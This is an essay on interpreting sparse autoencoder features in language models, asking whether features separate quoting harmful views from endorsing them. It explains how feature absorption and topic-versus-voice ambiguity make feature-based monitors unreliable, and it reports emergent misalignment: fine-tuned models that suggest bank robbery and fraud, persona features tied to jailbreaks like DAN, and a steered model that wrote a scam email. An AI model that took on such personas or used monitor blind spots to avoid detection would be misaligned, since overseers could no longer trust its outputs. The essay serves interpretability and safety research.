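The writer endorses the poisoning only in the second passage. One token from each claim gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first passage, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the second. If a researcher averages over each passage to get a single vector per text, both averages are (0.5, 0.5), so nothing computed from them can distinguish the historian from the poisoner. The gate gives zero for both averages, and lowering its threshold enough to make it fire on one would make it fire on the other.

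Taking the larger value of each coordinate doesn't help either, because both passages then give (1, 1) and the gate wrongly fires on the historian's passage. Applying the gate at each token before averaging does work, and gives 0 for the first passage and 0.25 for the second.

A weighted sum without a threshold fails even when we compute it token by token. If $s(c, e) = w_1 c + w_2 e + b$, then for any choice of weights

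$$s(1,0) + s(0,1) = s(0,0) + s(1,1)$$

and the two passages get the same average score. The information that is lost is the binding, the record of which attitude belongs to which claim. A probe on averaged vectors could still succeed if the model had already formed the combination at individual tokens and stored it in a third direction.

Listing the features that fire anywhere in a passage loses the binding in the same way, if the features for content and endorsement are separate. Whether features really accumulate like items in a bag is something that Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested with adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features that fire on "shovel" should keep firing when "yellow" comes before it, with some new ones added. In an artificial setting with known features, sufficiently wide autoencoders behaved like this. In language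 models, where the test used 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, the set of active features changed in ways that didn't match human judgments of how much the meaning had changed. (In a TopK autoencoder some loss is unavoidable, because the number of active features is fixed and a new one has to displace an old one.)

Putting "The commander wrote that" in front of a claim may turn off some of the claim's own features, rather than only adding an attribution feature. Features may also interact in later layers, so a content feature and an endorsement feature might have a large effect together even if each has little effect alone. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that the joint effect of several features on a model's output need not equal the sum of their separate effects, and proposes measuring this by removing the features in different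 combinations.

### Separate features or one joint feature

An autoencoder might learn separate features for poisoning and endorsement or a single feature for endorsed poisoning, and the sparsity penalty can favor either. Suppose the model represents poisoning and endorsement as perpendicular directions of length 1. Templeton and colleagues used a penalty that multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder column. Two separate features firing at strength 1 would then incur a total penalty of 2. A joint feature pointing along the sum has a column of length $\sqrt{2}$, so firing at strength 1 would incur a penalty of only about 1.41.

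But an autoencoder with only the joint feature could not describe the historian's quotation, where the poisoning occurs without the endorsement. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person wants to describe a tree standing alone, and then has to say something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient if the two also appear apart.

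The features the autoencoder learns therefore depend on its training texts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. This problem probably doesn't affect poisoning, since newspapers and detective novels describe poisonings without anyone defending them. Fraudulent emails are a harder case. If nearly every urgent request to confirm a bank password in the data came from a thief, the autoencoder could learn a single feature for both such requests and attempted theft.

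Larger autoencoders often divide a broad feature into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "math" dividing into "algebra", "geometry" and so on. This is harmless if the narrower features together cover everything the broad one did. Chanin and colleagues also found a more troublesome pattern, which they named feature absorption, in which a broad feature remains but stops firing on particular cases because a narrower feature represents the broad concept there instead.

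Chanin and colleagues' main example was a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with "s". It fired on most such words but not on "short", even though the model could spell "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to a probe for initial "s" as the broad feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with s" to the model's vector. When they removed that component, switching off the "short" feature no longer significantly affected the model's spelling.

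They reproduced absorption in an artificial setting with four known features. When the features fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. Then they changed the data so that feature 1 fired only when feature 0 did. The autoencoder now learned one feature for "0 but not 1" and another for "0 and 1 together". It still reconstructed the data perfectly, but used one active feature instead of two when 0 and 1 fired together. They also found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on real language models, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones.

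Every text that endorses a poisoning is about poisoning, just as every instance of "short" is a word beginning with "s". If a model has a distinct direction for endorsed poisoning, an autoencoder might therefore learn a "poisoning" feature that fires on news reports, novels and court records but not on texts whose writer approves. Its strongest examples would look exactly like those of an ordinary topic feature, and a monitor that relied on it would miss the texts that endorse poisoning. Nobody has shown this for endorsement, but Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption makes single features unreliable detectors of things like deceptive behaviour.

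Sparsity can also erase the narrower features. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a shared feature is cheaper than several specific ones. Suppose $k$ specific features are active at once, each adding a part of length $\alpha$ to what they share, and each active feature costs $\lambda$. Describing them separately costs $k\lambda$. Using only the shared feature costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is cheaper when

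$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For the sentence in which the commander "rightly" wrote that poisoning was right, the specific features would be "the commander approves" and "the writer approves". With $k = 2$, the threshold is $2\alpha^2$. If the difference between the two approvals is a small part of the model's vector, say $\alpha = 0.3$, any penalty per feature above 0.18 favours a single feature for "somebody approves". That feature is a voice feature, and the information about who approves is left in the reconstruction error.

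Researchers disagree about how far better autoencoders will solve these problems. Peng and colleagues predict that a broad feature lost to splitting will return if the autoencoder is large enough and its sparsity is well chosen. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and saw some broad features disappear and come back. About 70% of the features in the autoencoders of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes. But these results are not direct evidence about features at individual tokens, where the binding between a claim and its speaker has to be encoded.

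*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) instead trains broad and narrow features together, adds a constraint on how the two contribute to the reconstruction, and reports that this finds related pairs much better than earlier methods. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared current autoencoders on visual data and still found that absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies.

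Endorsement might also be spread over several features that mean something only in combination. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of features that fire together more often than chance would predict. In the small language model GPT-2, one feature looked like a duplicate of the feature for "Tuesday" when examined alone, so anyone labelling features one at a time would have mislabelled it. When it fired alongside the feature for any day of the week, it indicated that no space came before the word.

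Another group of features comes closer to encoding force. It separated "how" in questions ("How did you guys meet?") from "how" in remarks about degree ("how difficult this issue is"), and several of its features fired together on ambiguous phrases such as "how I train you". This distinction is grammatical, however, and a rhetorical question has the grammar of a question even though the speaker isn't really asking anything. Such groups became smaller and rarer as the autoencoders grew wider, so they may partly result from having too few features.

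### What two theories of force would predict

The philosophical dispute about force suggests different things to look for inside a model. These suggestions are conjecture, because the philosophers were explaining what speakers do, not how a network stores information.

In their introduction to a collection on the subject, Schmitz and Mras, in *Introduction*, call the view that content is neutral a "plus account", since asserting adds something to it. They call Hanks's view that force is built in and sometimes cancelled a "minus account". Suppose $\mathbf{p}$ is a model's vector for the claim that poisoning the well was right. On the simplest translation of the two views,

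| | Neutral content | Cancelled force |
|---|---|---|
| Claim asserted | $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{f}$ | $\mathbf{p}$ |
| Claim supposed | $\mathbf{p}$ | $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{k}$ |

where $\mathbf{f}$ is a mark of assertion and $\mathbf{k}$ a mark of cancellation. The neutral-content view predicts a feature that fires on plain assertions and is silent inside if-clauses. The cancelled-force view predicts the reverse. It may seem odd that a minus account adds a vector, but Schmitz and Mras report that Hanks has conceded that the word "cancellation" is misleading here. An if-clause contains more than a bare assertion does, not less.

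A sparse autoencoder would give biased evidence for choosing between them. Suppose 90% of the tokens in its training data belong to asserted claims. A feature for assertion would have to fire on 90% of tokens. The autoencoder could instead include $\mathbf{f}$ in the constant $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ that it adds to every reconstruction, and learn a feature pointing the opposite way that fires on the other 10%. The second arrangement is much sparser, so training would tend to produce what looks like a cancellation feature even in a model that works as Frege would expect.

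Comparing different contexts might be more informative. If assertion adds one thing, as the neutral-content view holds, then an if-clause, a line spoken on stage and a quoted sentence all lack it, and the difference between asserted and unasserted versions of a claim should have a component common to all three. *Varieties of cancellation*, by Hanks, denies that there is one general explanation of how force gets cancelled. "If" and the stage may need different explanations, which suggests several unrelated features. Finding separate features for "if" and for quotation would not refute the neutral-content view, though, since any model needs to represent those words to predict text. The two views differ over whether a common component remains after we account for these separate features.

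Given Recanati's two senses of force, we should expect two kinds of feature, one for the form of a clause and one for the speaker's commitment to it. The second clause has the form of a command in "If it rains, close the door!" and of a statement in "If it rains, the streets get wet". The clause keeps its form inside the conditional, but the speaker isn't committed to it. A feature for form should therefore keep firing there when a feature for commitment stops. Sentences joined by "and" are a useful control, because the speaker is still committed to both clauses. If a commitment feature stopped firing in "Poisoning the well was right and the river is clean", it would be responding to complicated sentences in general.

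### When mention does the harm

A perfect endorsement feature would not activate on a historian quoting a view without endorsing it, but some quotations do harm whatever the person quoting thinks of them. Slurs are the case philosophers have studied most. Gray (2024), in *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances*, describes a Wisconsin school district that fired a Black security guard for repeating a racial slur while telling a student not to call him that. The district's zero-tolerance policy made no exception for mention. The district rehired him after a petition.

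The philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore hold that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, not because of what they mean. On their theory the prohibition is on saying the word, so quoting a slur still breaks it, even though quotation marks may stop the word from having its usual effect on what the sentence means.

Gray objects that breaking a prohibition explains only one kind of offence. Hearing a taboo word can cause shock or distress, which Gray calls affective offence. Moral offence is a response to wrongdoing. When a witness in court repeats a defendant's slur, people in the room may feel both, but their moral offence is properly directed at the defendant. Christopher Hom, who thinks slurs have insulting content, similarly warns that squeamishness is a poor guide to whether anyone has been insulted, because people feel it even about innocent words that sound like slurs.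 Rinner and Hieke defend the same kind of theory by arguing that a quoted slur still makes hearers think of its content, and that this can hurt them.

Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues (2023), in *Slurs in quarantine*, asked how offensive people found Italian slurs in plain statements, direct quotations, mixed quotations and indirect reports. The slurs were less offensive in all three kinds of report than in plain statements, but still offensive. Unlike ordinary insults, they were more offensive in indirect reports than in direct quotations. The researchers suggest that speakers use quotation marks to distance themselves from the slur. *Slurs and Negation* (2016) found that slurs remained offensive in conditionals and questions, were less offensive in indirect reports and were hardly offensive under negation.

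These gradations are hard for Anderson and Lepore to explain, because the prohibited word occurs in every version. *How bad is it to report a slur?*, an earlier study by Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi, drew that conclusion from its results on indirect reports. A defender could reply that some settings relax the prohibition. The ratings also don't separate distress from moral disapproval, so they can't settle Gray's objection. Antony's *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs* (2025) replies to a newer theory by Una Stojnić and Lepore that attributes the offence to the articulation of a slur. Antony answers that the articulation offends because hearers recognize it as a particular word.

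A feature that fires on a slur in every context would be useful for protecting readers from distress, but it would give false alarms to someone trying to detect the writer's contempt.

Dangerous instructions can do harm even when they are only quoted. If the historian quotes the commander's recipe for a poison in full, with the quantities and the order of the steps, a reader can follow it as well as the commander's soldiers did. An indirect report or a translation would work equally well. Unlike a slur, the recipe is no less harmful if the writer condemns it, since a reader can still follow instructions that begin "Nobody should ever mix these in the following proportions." A detector for this kind of harm therefore needs to measure how much usable detail the content includes. "The commander wrote that he had used arsenic" gives a would-be poisoner almost no help, even if the historian adds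 that he was right to use it.

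## Reading a feature by what makes it fire

Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly. For features connected with wrongdoing, these texts support two readings. A fraud feature might fire on anything about fraud (the topic reading), or only when somebody in the text, not necessarily the writer, talks as a fraudster would (the voice reading).

### Features as topics

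Templeton and colleagues did most to establish the topic reading with their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, although they didn't use the term. For each feature that seemed relevant to safety, they published a few of the twenty passages on which it fired most strongly. They then steered the model by "clamping" the feature, or holding it at a multiple of the highest value they had observed.

One feature fires on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program. It also fires on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a USB drive inside, although the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text. When they clamped the feature, Claude wrote a program that opened a network port and sent the user's input there. The program had helpful comments and variable names like "socket_backdoor". Someone planting a real backdoor would be unlikely to label it, so the program looks more like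 an exercise from a security course, as we might expect if the feature represents backdoors as a subject.

The scam email feature is similar. Two of the five displayed passages come from people chatting about suspicious emails. The other three read like scam letters, but at least two appear under forum members' usernames and are probably jokes. So the feature fires strongly on complaints about scams and parodies of them, and it may do so without any text from a real scammer. Yet it also affected whether Claude would write a scam. Claude refused to write an email requesting money, but when the researchers clamped the feature at ten times its maximum, it wrote a straightforward appeal for $1,000,000. This is consistent with the topic reading, because an email that asks for money and has to do with scams will normally be a scam.

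The best evidence for the topic reading comes from a refusal. Templeton and colleagues estimated how much each feature pushed the model towards a particular next word. If a feature has activation $a_i$ and direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient, which records how the model's preference for the word responds to small changes in its vector, the estimate is

$$a_i\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

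Researchers asked Claude how to synthesize methamphetamine and started its answer with "I". The feature with the highest estimated effect on the next word, "cannot", was a general harm feature that fires on texts describing drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. A model has to recognize that a request is about drugs to refuse it on those grounds, whereas we would expect a feature for approving of crime to make refusal less likely. This estimate is for a single prompt, but in two other examples, where the researchers also switched the features off one at a time, the estimates correlated at 0.8 with the measured effects.

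Features for attitudes can work like features for topics too. Given the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the two features that did most to make "sad" more likely than "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The narrator expresses neither feeling. The model apparently infers John's mood from the quotation using features that fire on anybody's sadness.

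Clamping a feature for hatred and slurs at twenty times its maximum activation made Claude alternate between racist abuse and attacks on itself for producing it. At one point it called itself a "deplorable bot". Templeton and colleagues found this unnerving and thought it suggested a sort of internal conflict. Another possible explanation is that the feature covers the whole subject of racism. Writing on that subject contains both slurs and denunciations of people who use them, so the feature could encourage both.

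The researchers warned against reading malice into features. They asked Claude questions such as "What is it like to be you?" and looked for features that fired on these but not on a question about the weather. These included features for ghosts and souls, for being trapped, and for AI that escapes human control and threatens humanity. They pointed out that Claude might use the feature for threatening AI to explain that it is trained to be harmless, since it is hard to deny being dangerous without representing danger. Features for deceit or power-seeking did not surprise them, because the training data is full of stories about betrayal, flatterers and killer robots.

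The same list included one feature for quotation marks and reported speech and another for negation, so the autoencoder had learned some of what is needed to distinguish mention from use. But a list of the features that fire on a prompt doesn't show which claim the quotation marks enclose, so it leaves the binding problem unsolved.

### Discussing a flaw and containing one

The features that Templeton and colleagues found often respond both to abstract discussion of a thing and to concrete examples of it, which makes mention and use harder to tell apart. Their unsafe code feature, for instance, fires on prose about security vulnerabilities and on code that contains them. They found this encouraging, and hoped that an autoencoder whose training text includes abstract discussion of a danger would also catch specific instances. Such an ability would be valuable because people write about biological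 weapons far more often than they build them, and a feature learned from the writing might recognize a real case.

If a feature responds to both use and mention, its firing doesn't tell us which one occurred. Suppose a company scans 1,000 messages, of which 10 attempt fraud and 90 discuss it in warnings, complaints and news reports. A feature that responds to both kinds will fire on all 100. It will catch every fraud attempt, but 90% of its alarms will be false. The false positive rate will look much better, at about 9%, because 900 of the 990 harmless messages have nothing to do with fraud.

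A concrete example can also be a mention rather than a use. A security textbook includes vulnerable code to show students what to avoid. The code contains the flaw, but the author displays it as a sample, much as a writer displays a word by putting it in quotation marks. Templeton and colleagues used a small set of secure and vulnerable programs to help find their unsafe code feature, and the vulnerable programs in such a set are samples in the same sense.

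Their code error feature comes closer to detecting errors themselves. It fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. None of these bugs comes with discussion of errors. But the feature's strongest examples include a function called "thisFunctionCrashes", which somebody presumably wrote to demonstrate a crash.

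Steering can make a model write flawed code without discussing the flaw. With the unsafe code feature set to five times its maximum activation, Claude wrote a short C program that copied a string into a space one byte too small and never freed the memory. Nothing in the program pointed out either mistake. The feature that responds to talk about vulnerabilities can therefore also make the model create one, which fits the topic reading less well than the labeled backdoor did.

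A more general objection is that the strongest examples are a poor sample of what a feature does. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 response to the study, argues that naming features after these examples creates a false sense of security. By the study's own grading, the median text on which the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires is irrelevant to the bridge. The name fits only when the feature fires very strongly, which the essay estimates by eye at less than 10% of the time. An alarm that shut down an AI whenever the code error feature fired would therefore go off far too often, and raising the threshold would make it miss some real errors.

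One reader replied that weak activations matter less because removing them harms the model's predictions less. Templeton and colleagues likewise say that the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour. This is a good defence of labels that describe what a feature mainly does, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the feature as an alarm. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on the poisoner's assertion and 2 on the historian's quotation. The twenty strongest examples might then all come from poisoners, and a researcher would call it an approval feature without noticing that it also fires on historians' quotations. A threshold of 5 would separate the two texts, but the researcher would have to look at weaker examples to discover that.

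It's also unclear whether a given feature will turn up again in another autoencoder. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* lists 22 safety features from the smallest of the three autoencoders, including one for the word "vulnerability" itself, and finds related features in the largest for only 7 of them. A commenter on the essay objected that the published lists were not exhaustive and bet, at 80% confidence, that a proper search would find matches for at least some of the others.

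### Moral features

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied moral features more systematically, in 14 models. They relied on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of these foundations they collected about 200 one-sentence scenes in which somebody does wrong. In one scene for care, "you see" a girl laughing at a student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. They took each model's vector at the last token of every scene and subtracted the average for scenes that merely break a social convention:

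$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{care}} = \overline{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{care}} - \overline{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{convention}}$$

To check these directions, they used Reddit posts that people had already labeled by foundation. In all seven models not yet trained as assistants, posts about each of the five foundations scored higher along that foundation's direction than comparison posts did. The separation was modest. In the model where it was clearest, a post about a foundation outscored a comparison post about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

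They then looked for the sparse autoencoder features whose directions were closest to the moral ones. GPT-5.1 labeled these features from their strongest examples, and human reviewers corrected about 8% of the labels. In a Llama model, several care features had labels like "Descriptions of large-scale suffering and atrocities", and one of these fired on a mention of Christopher Marlowe's play *The Massacre at Paris*. A Qwen model had care features for condemning bullying and for definitions of compassion. The "care" category therefore includes describing cruelty, condemning it and defining its opposite, which is a sensible grouping by subject but covers very different attitudes.

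Yu and colleagues did not test whether any feature separates discussing a wrong from approving of it, and their scenes could not have shown this. Neither the observer who sees the girl laughing nor the observer in the scenes about conventions expresses an opinion. If a model encodes the observer's attitude, the subtraction removes whatever the two sets share. It would leave any disapproval that the model infers from the moral scenes, but the scenes do not contrast disapproval with approval. A second version of each scene, in which the observer joins in the laughter, would have provided that comparison.

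GPT-5.1 also recorded whether each feature leaned towards virtue or vice, but Yu and colleagues left this out of their tables for lack of space. This label would not have distinguished a sermon against cruelty from a boast about it, since both are about a vice.

The steering results are more informative. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding a foundation's direction raised the model's score for that foundation on a questionnaire about moral values, roughly in proportion to the amount added. The care direction came from scenes of people being cruel, yet adding it made models' answers put more weight on care. We would expect the opposite if the direction encoded approval of cruelty. The result is equally compatible with the direction encoding disapproval of cruelty and with it encoding the topic of suffering, since representing that topic more strongly may lead a model to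 rate preventing suffering as more important.

### Features as voices

The main evidence for the voice reading comes from research into emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. If the examples contain a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as insecure code, the model sometimes becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that bad advice has the same effect. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in a single field, such as health or law. When they asked a model fine-tuned on bad car maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

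To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, 64 of which fire on each token. They ran the same test conversations through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of 1,000 candidates from this ranking and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while making no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting these features from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned.

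The number of each feature is its place in the ranking, so #10 had the tenth-largest rise. These five are the most relevant here:

| Feature | Name | Strongest examples in web text |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Quotes from morally questionable characters |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Long passages of sarcastically bad advice |
| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Sarcasm in reported speech |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters |
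| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |

Feature #10 had the strongest effect on misalignment. Wang and colleagues print three of the web texts that activate it most strongly. In the first, two captured airmen laugh about the mansions they shelled during the Second World War. The second is a mock history that praises "always humble Texans" for bringing back slavery with German prisoners. The third, a news report about an Australian award for sexist remarks, repeats a slogan about rape that students had printed on drink holders. The award's organiser calls that year's list the worst in recent memory.

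None of the three writers endorses the offensive material. The first quotes it, the second is being ironic, and the third repeats it in a report on an award meant to shame people for such remarks. The passages' subjects have little in common, but someone in each passage, or someone the writer is imitating, talks about cruelty as if it were fine or funny. The voice reading explains this much better than the topic reading does.

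In chat transcripts, feature #10 fires on requests for offensive jokes and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Jailbreaks often ask the model to play a character with no scruples. One user asked for a career counselor who ignores morality and the law. Wang and colleagues conclude that the feature represents a persona, by which they mean a simulated character with consistent traits.

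Feature #31 is harder to classify. One of its strongest examples is a football report in which an assistant coach answers questions with discipline "laced with sarcasm", and another describes a politician who adopts a sarcastic tone. The reporters mention sarcasm without being sarcastic, so the feature could represent sarcasm as a topic. But steering with it made GPT-4o give factually wrong answers. Steering with a topic feature might be expected to make the model bring up sarcasm, whereas a model speaking sarcastically says things that are false if taken literally. The strongest examples fit both readings, but the steering result favours the reading that the feature represents a sarcastic voice. In chat data, the feature also fires both on instructions to be sarcastic and on the sarcastic answers that follow.

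Templeton and colleagues had found something similar in Claude. One feature fires on sycophantic praise, such as film characters hailing "the honest, greatest, and most popular Emperor Nero". Another fires on sarcastic praise, such as a forum user's remark about somebody's "massive intellect". Both kinds of text use compliments, so their wording alone doesn't easily separate them. An autoencoder can therefore learn features that respond to how speakers mean their words, at least when the sarcasm is this heavy.

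### How sarcasm becomes bad advice

It is puzzling that features for sarcasm make a model give seemingly sincere harmful advice. A sarcastic writer who recommends ignoring climate change thinks people should not ignore it. If the model had learned the writer's opinion along with the words, feature #89 should have improved its advice.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas from its original training data, and that fine-tuning strengthens whichever ones make the new examples more probable. A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Treat the model as a mixture of voices $v$, each with its own probability of giving a certain answer:

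$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_v P(v)\,P(\text{answer}\mid v)$$

Suppose a helpful voice has 99% of the weight and a sarcastic one has 1%. A training example tells the user never to see a doctor. The helpful voice would give this answer once in 10,000 times and the sarcastic voice once in 100. By Bayes' rule, the sarcastic voice's share after one such example is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.01}{0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.50$$

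After a second example it is about 99%. Real fine-tuning changes a model in small steps and doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but it pushes the model in the same direction. A voice that gives bad medical advice probably gives bad financial advice too, so the change spreads to other subjects.

The calculation also partly solves the puzzle. A quack who believes nobody should see a doctor and a satirist who mocks such quacks might write the same sentence. The training examples contain only that sentence, without the magazine's name or the absurd headline that would show a reader it was a joke. Training on them therefore strengthens both voices, and when the fine-tuned model later produces text in the satirist's voice, its readers don't have those clues either.

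This fits the accounts of irony in which the ironist pretends to be a fool or echoes one. To predict the next sentence of a satirical advice column, a model needs to represent what the fool would recommend. The columnist's contempt for the fool also affects the text, but less directly, through exaggeration and choice of genre. A feature could represent the fool's views while other features represent the contempt. Steering with that feature would then produce the fool's recommendations without the satire.

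How Wang and colleagues scored the answers probably contributed too. They counted satirical or absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, so a sarcasm feature could only be among the ten their search found if many of its answers seemed serious.

Some of the humour did survive. The obviously wrong training answers were often cartoonish, and models trained on them activated #31 and #55 more strongly and gave more satirical or absurd answers. Subtly wrong answers contained more technical detail, and training on them tended to raise #249, a feature for understatement, instead. Features also differed in the harm they did. Steering GPT-4o with #10 led it to recommend more illegal acts without reducing its accuracy, while steering with #31 did reduce its accuracy. Wang and colleagues caution, however, that no fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the effect of any single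 feature.

### Evidence for and against personas

Models' written reasoning provides some support for the persona account without relying on anybody's interpretation of a feature. Wang and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's o3-mini by rewarding them for incorrect answers. In their reasoning, these models mentioned personas other than ChatGPT more often than models rewarded for correct answers did. Some referred to a "bad boy persona", and others to "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a character from a well-known jailbreak. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything it computes.

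Feature #10 was also a good detector of misalignment. Its rise during fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. It rose substantially even when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. But models fine-tuned on data written by people sometimes gave mildly misaligned answers without much activity in #10. Wang and colleagues attribute most of these answers to incoherence, and think they have a different cause from the misalignment that follows bad synthetic advice.

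Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to play any character, though they accept that it may also shift the model towards a darker one. They asked models from four families to answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people, ten times each. If a villain had simply replaced the usual assistant, the model should still be able to answer as any of the 100, but the answers became cruder. The original GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, compared with 48% after fine-tuning on secure code.

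The models also became less consistent within a role. GPT-4o answered the same question repeatedly as the same person, on a scale from 0 to 5. After training on insecure code, its highest and lowest ratings differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with 2 cases after training on secure code and none in the original model. The model trained on insecure code could still follow instructions, since it made no mistakes when asked to look up numbers in a table and reply in the same format.

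Costa and Vicente then looked inside one model, Qwen3-235B, to see how many directions its vectors used to distinguish 1,000 personas. They measured this with the participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along direction $i$. Equal variation along ten directions gives 10, and variation along only one gives 1. The ratio was lower after training on insecure code than in the original or the secure version, most clearly in the last layers. The comparison rests on one training run per condition, and ordinary fine-tuning accounts for much of the loss of consistency: by their measure, consistency fell by 60% on average after training on secure code and by 75% after insecure code.

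They also cite a finding by Li and colleagues that fits poorly with the simplest version of the persona account. A prompt's distance from the average training example predicts whether the fine-tuned model will answer it harmfully. This relationship is different when a model is only told to play an evil persona. If fine-tuning only switched that persona on, the relationship should be the same in both cases.

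These results make it risky to assume that feature #10 still picks out one coherent character in a model whose characters have started to blur together. They don't undermine the interpretation of #10 in the original GPT-4o, where its strongest examples and its effects agree.

### Whose voice it is

A harder problem for the voice reading is that a voice feature doesn't show whose voice it is. If #10 were used as an alarm on individual texts, it would flag the journalist who reported on the sexism award as well as an assistant that had started making sexist remarks itself. We would expect the same false alarm under the topic reading, but for a different reason.

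Wang and colleagues largely avoided the problem by comparing two models on the same conversations. If a test conversation quoted somebody offensive, the quotation would raise #10 in both models, and most of its effect would disappear when they subtracted one average from the other. The remaining difference had to come from the fine-tuning. This works for deciding whether training has changed a model, but not for monitoring a single answer, because there is no baseline to subtract.

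Some of the ten features don't fit the idea of a bad character very well either. Feature #573 fires on reflective first-person prose, and #401 on miscellaneous fiction and other narration. One of the strongest examples for #55, "sarcasm in fiction", reads like a political essay, whose author jokes to a man called Kolya about having come to debase the moral order of his society. The sarcastic speaker there is the author rather than a fictional character. If a feature fires on both sarcastic authors and sarcastic characters, nobody can tell from it alone whether the writer is being sarcastic or describing somebody who is. That requires something else in the model, perhaps separate directions for the present speaker and for other speakers.

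## Reading a feature by what it makes the model do

The texts that activate a feature show what the model was reading when the feature fired, but not what the later layers did. Two features could fire on the same descriptions of poisoning, yet one might lead the model to refuse a request and the other might lead it to write a recipe. Some researchers and philosophers conclude that we should interpret a feature by how the rest of the model uses it.

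### Producers and consumers

The philosophical form of this view responds to a problem with defining a mental state's content by its causes alone. Suppose a mental state represents whatever causes it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan sees a small fox and believes there is a cat. But a fox caused the state, so on this theory the state means "a cat or a small fox", and Joan hasn't made a mistake. Nobody could ever make one, because whatever caused an apparent mistake would be part of what the state represents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

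A feature that fires on both the poisoner's assertion and the historian's quotation raises the same problem. If the feature means whatever makes it fire, it means "approval of poisoning, or a quotation of such approval", and neither firing is an error. A researcher who calls the historian's text a false alarm is assuming that the feature means approval by the writer, and nothing in the list of texts supports that assumption.

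Ruth Millikan's solution distinguishes the producer of a signal from the consumer that responds to it. David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Monkeys that hear one call run into the trees, while other calls make them look up or look down. The first call means that there is a leopard, because running into a tree is the right response to a leopard. If a monkey gives that call on seeing a harmless antelope, the call still means "leopard" and is false, since the monkeys had no need to climb a tree.

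On most theories of this kind, a signal gets its function from natural selection, which makes them hard to apply to language models because the models didn't evolve. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss the problem using Davidson's "Swampman", an exact copy of a person that lightning creates in a swamp. Swampman has no history, so on the traditional theory its thoughts have no content. Nicholas Shea replies that it would acquire content as it learned from feedback and settled into successful patterns of behaviour. Training could give a model's features functions in a similar way. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also argues that language models can meet this kind of condition, because in learning to predict text they build internal representations that help them predict what comes next, such as representations of the state of a game board.

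The consumers of a feature inside a model are the later layers. Landau and Keren recommend tracing which components use a representation and for what task, since correlations alone aren't enough to establish what it represents. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a related point about probes, which may decode information that no later layer can use. Similarly, a botanist can learn about past droughts from a tree's rings, though the tree doesn't use that information.

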